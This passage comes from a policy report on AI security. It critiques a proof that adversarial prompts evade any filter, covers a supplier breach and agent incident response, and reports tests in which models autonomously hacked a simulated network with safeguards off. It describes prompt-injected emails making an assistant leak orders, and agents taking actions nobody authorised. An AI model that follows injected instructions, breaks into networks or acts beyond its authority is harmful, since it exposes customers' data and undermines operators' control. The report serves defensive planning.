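NIST (2026) announced on 9 June that a mathematical proof supported a move to continuous monitoring and updating for AI security. Apostol Vassilev, one of Hamin's co-authors, published the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). It extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

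Vassilev considers a company with a policy on which prompts its AI system must refuse. He represents all the company's filters and monitoring as a "checker", which confirms a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. He first assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. The number of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because an attacker can always add harmless text to an existing one. The proof has five steps:

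1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for at least one forbidden prompt. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms it.
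4. That program is short, because n appears in it only once and takes up about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, this is about 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020.
5. A program of 10,020 bits has now produced a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt.

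Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which the steps above do not show. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. Under Vassilev's own definitions, the policy blocks the prompts in question. A filter that refused every email would let no attack through, although it would be useless to the retailer.

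The conclusion may still be right in practice, and Vassilev offers evidence for it that is stronger, for the retailer, than the theorem. He points out that language is ambiguous enough for attackers to disguise a request in countless ways, and he cites research in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, so the number of possible prompts is finite but too large to test them all. He assumes that the system has every program that outputs strings up to that length. In one branch of this proof, the statement about program length is false, so a checker that does not confirm it has not failed.

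Vassilev writes that adding newly discovered attacks to a policy "may be effective", because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. He does not prove that monitoring and updating work, and by his argument the updated policy has limits too. His proof covers only attacks through prompts, so it does not apply to a provider that replaces its model or to an intruder with a stolen password. It also gives no estimate of how often prompt attacks succeed.

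*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about hypothetical systems with general intelligence: an algorithm can check such a system at a fixed moment but cannot establish that the result will still hold after the system changes itself. The retailer's assistant doesn't rewrite itself, so the retailer can test each new version. ETSI could support this by requiring retests after major updates, which it currently only recommends.

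### Evidence after a supplier's incident

A firm that monitors its own assistant closely may still know little about an attack on a supplier. In May 2026 an attacker used the official release process of TanStack, an open-source software library, to publish 84 malicious versions across 42 packages. OpenAI later disclosed that the attack affected two employees' devices and that limited credential material was taken from some internal code repositories. It said it had found no evidence that the attacker had compromised customer data, OpenAI's intellectual property or its published software.

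In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma argues that such a statement can start a customer's investigation but should not be its only evidence. OpenAI can describe what happened on its own systems, but each customer has to find out what happened on theirs. Sharma adds that not every attack on a software supplier counts as a serious incident under the Act.

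If OpenAI hosts the retailer's translation model, the retailer can check some things itself but has to trust OpenAI or TanStack for the rest.

| Question | Evidence the retailer can collect | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did the retailer install a malicious package? | Its inventory of installed versions, compared with the list of 84 | That the list is complete |
| Did anyone misuse the retailer's access keys? | Logs of when and where the keys were used | OpenAI's account of which credentials were stolen |
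| Did the translation model change? | Results from the weekly test emails, before and after the attack | That nobody tampered with the model in a way the tests would miss |
| Did the retailer follow OpenAI's instructions? | A record that it updated certain Mac apps before the 26 June deadline | That the updates were sufficient |

The retailer should already have the inventory and some of the logs, because the ETSI baseline requires both. It will have the weekly results only if it followed the recommendation to monitor performance, because it cannot find out afterwards how the model behaved in April.

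OpenAI also reported that it had hired an outside investigator, revoked credentials, temporarily restricted the release of new code and replaced its security certificates. The ETSI baseline does not clearly require this much disclosure. It says Developers "shall" tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve (5.1.3-2) and about security updates. A Developer that had contained an attack could therefore announce a new version of an app without explaining why customers needed it.

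### Dividing responsibility for an incident

Investigators often need evidence from several companies. After the attack by email, the retailer has the message, the tool supplier may have a record of what the assistant sent, and the model's developer can best explain why the model followed the instructions in the message. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to have incident plans, but it does not require them to agree on who will lead an investigation or share evidence.

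NIST held a workshop on such problems on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published its findings in November as IR 8621. NIST's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying responsibilities "across model developers, deployers, and users" as future work. NIST also plans to work on evidence collection and information sharing, and to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response.

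One speaker, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity, rejected both the view that existing incident plans already cover AI and the view that firms need to start again. In the abstract of his talk, published by NIST (2026), he identifies four places where ordinary plans fail for agents:

- **Detection:** the signs of an attack may be in the model's reasoning, where network monitoring will not find them.
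- **Containment:** the firm has to restrict what the agent is authorised to do. Disconnecting part of the network may not be enough. The retailer would withdraw the assistant's permission to send email.
- **Recovery:** the firm needs evidence of how it handled the incident, as well as repaired software.
- **Investigation:** nobody can reconstruct what the agent did unless the firm captured the necessary details beforehand.

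For the retailer, those details would include the model version, settings, email text and tool responses. Logs that meet ETSI's general requirement to record "system and user actions" might not include all of them.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. An assistant that leaks orders because an attacker's email told it to therefore falls outside the definition, though the advice on keeping evidence would still help.

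NIST plans one project to update the guidance on attacks against AI and another to cover misuse and malfunction, according to its *AI Incident Management* workshop slides. The retailer may not know which guidance applies when it first discovers the leak, because an assistant that sends out customer records by mistake looks much like one that an attacker has manipulated.

### Is baseline effort still enough?

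AI is also making conventional attacks cheaper and faster. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. The network had stronger security than the one a model first defeated in April, and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

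The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking. There was no security team to detect or stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The test does not show that someone using the public version could do the same to a real company.

Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, an attacker could afford to try thousands of small firms, including a ten-person retailer that may once have been too small to interest a skilled attacker. The test targeted a company network, not an AI system, but the retailer keeps its model, logs and access keys on such a network. An intruder could replace the model's weights or delete evidence from the logs.

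Basic precautions are still worthwhile because most known attacks are less sophisticated. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Over the summer, models from four American companies reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The baseline's requirements on access control and updates address weaknesses like these.

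The baseline is weaker on how quickly firms must act. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and apply patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A firm can meet ETSI's update requirement while taking weeks to install an update, and meet its logging requirement without checking the logs until long after a five-hour attack has ended.

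AISI's test doesn't measure the benefit of faster monitoring, because nobody was defending the network. Repeating it with a security team, or with automatic alerts that a small firm could afford, would show whether ETSI should require log analysis. Few small firms can pay someone to watch their systems all night, so in the meantime the retailer could automatically cut off the assistant's access to the order database after an unusual number of lookups and have an employee restore it in the morning.
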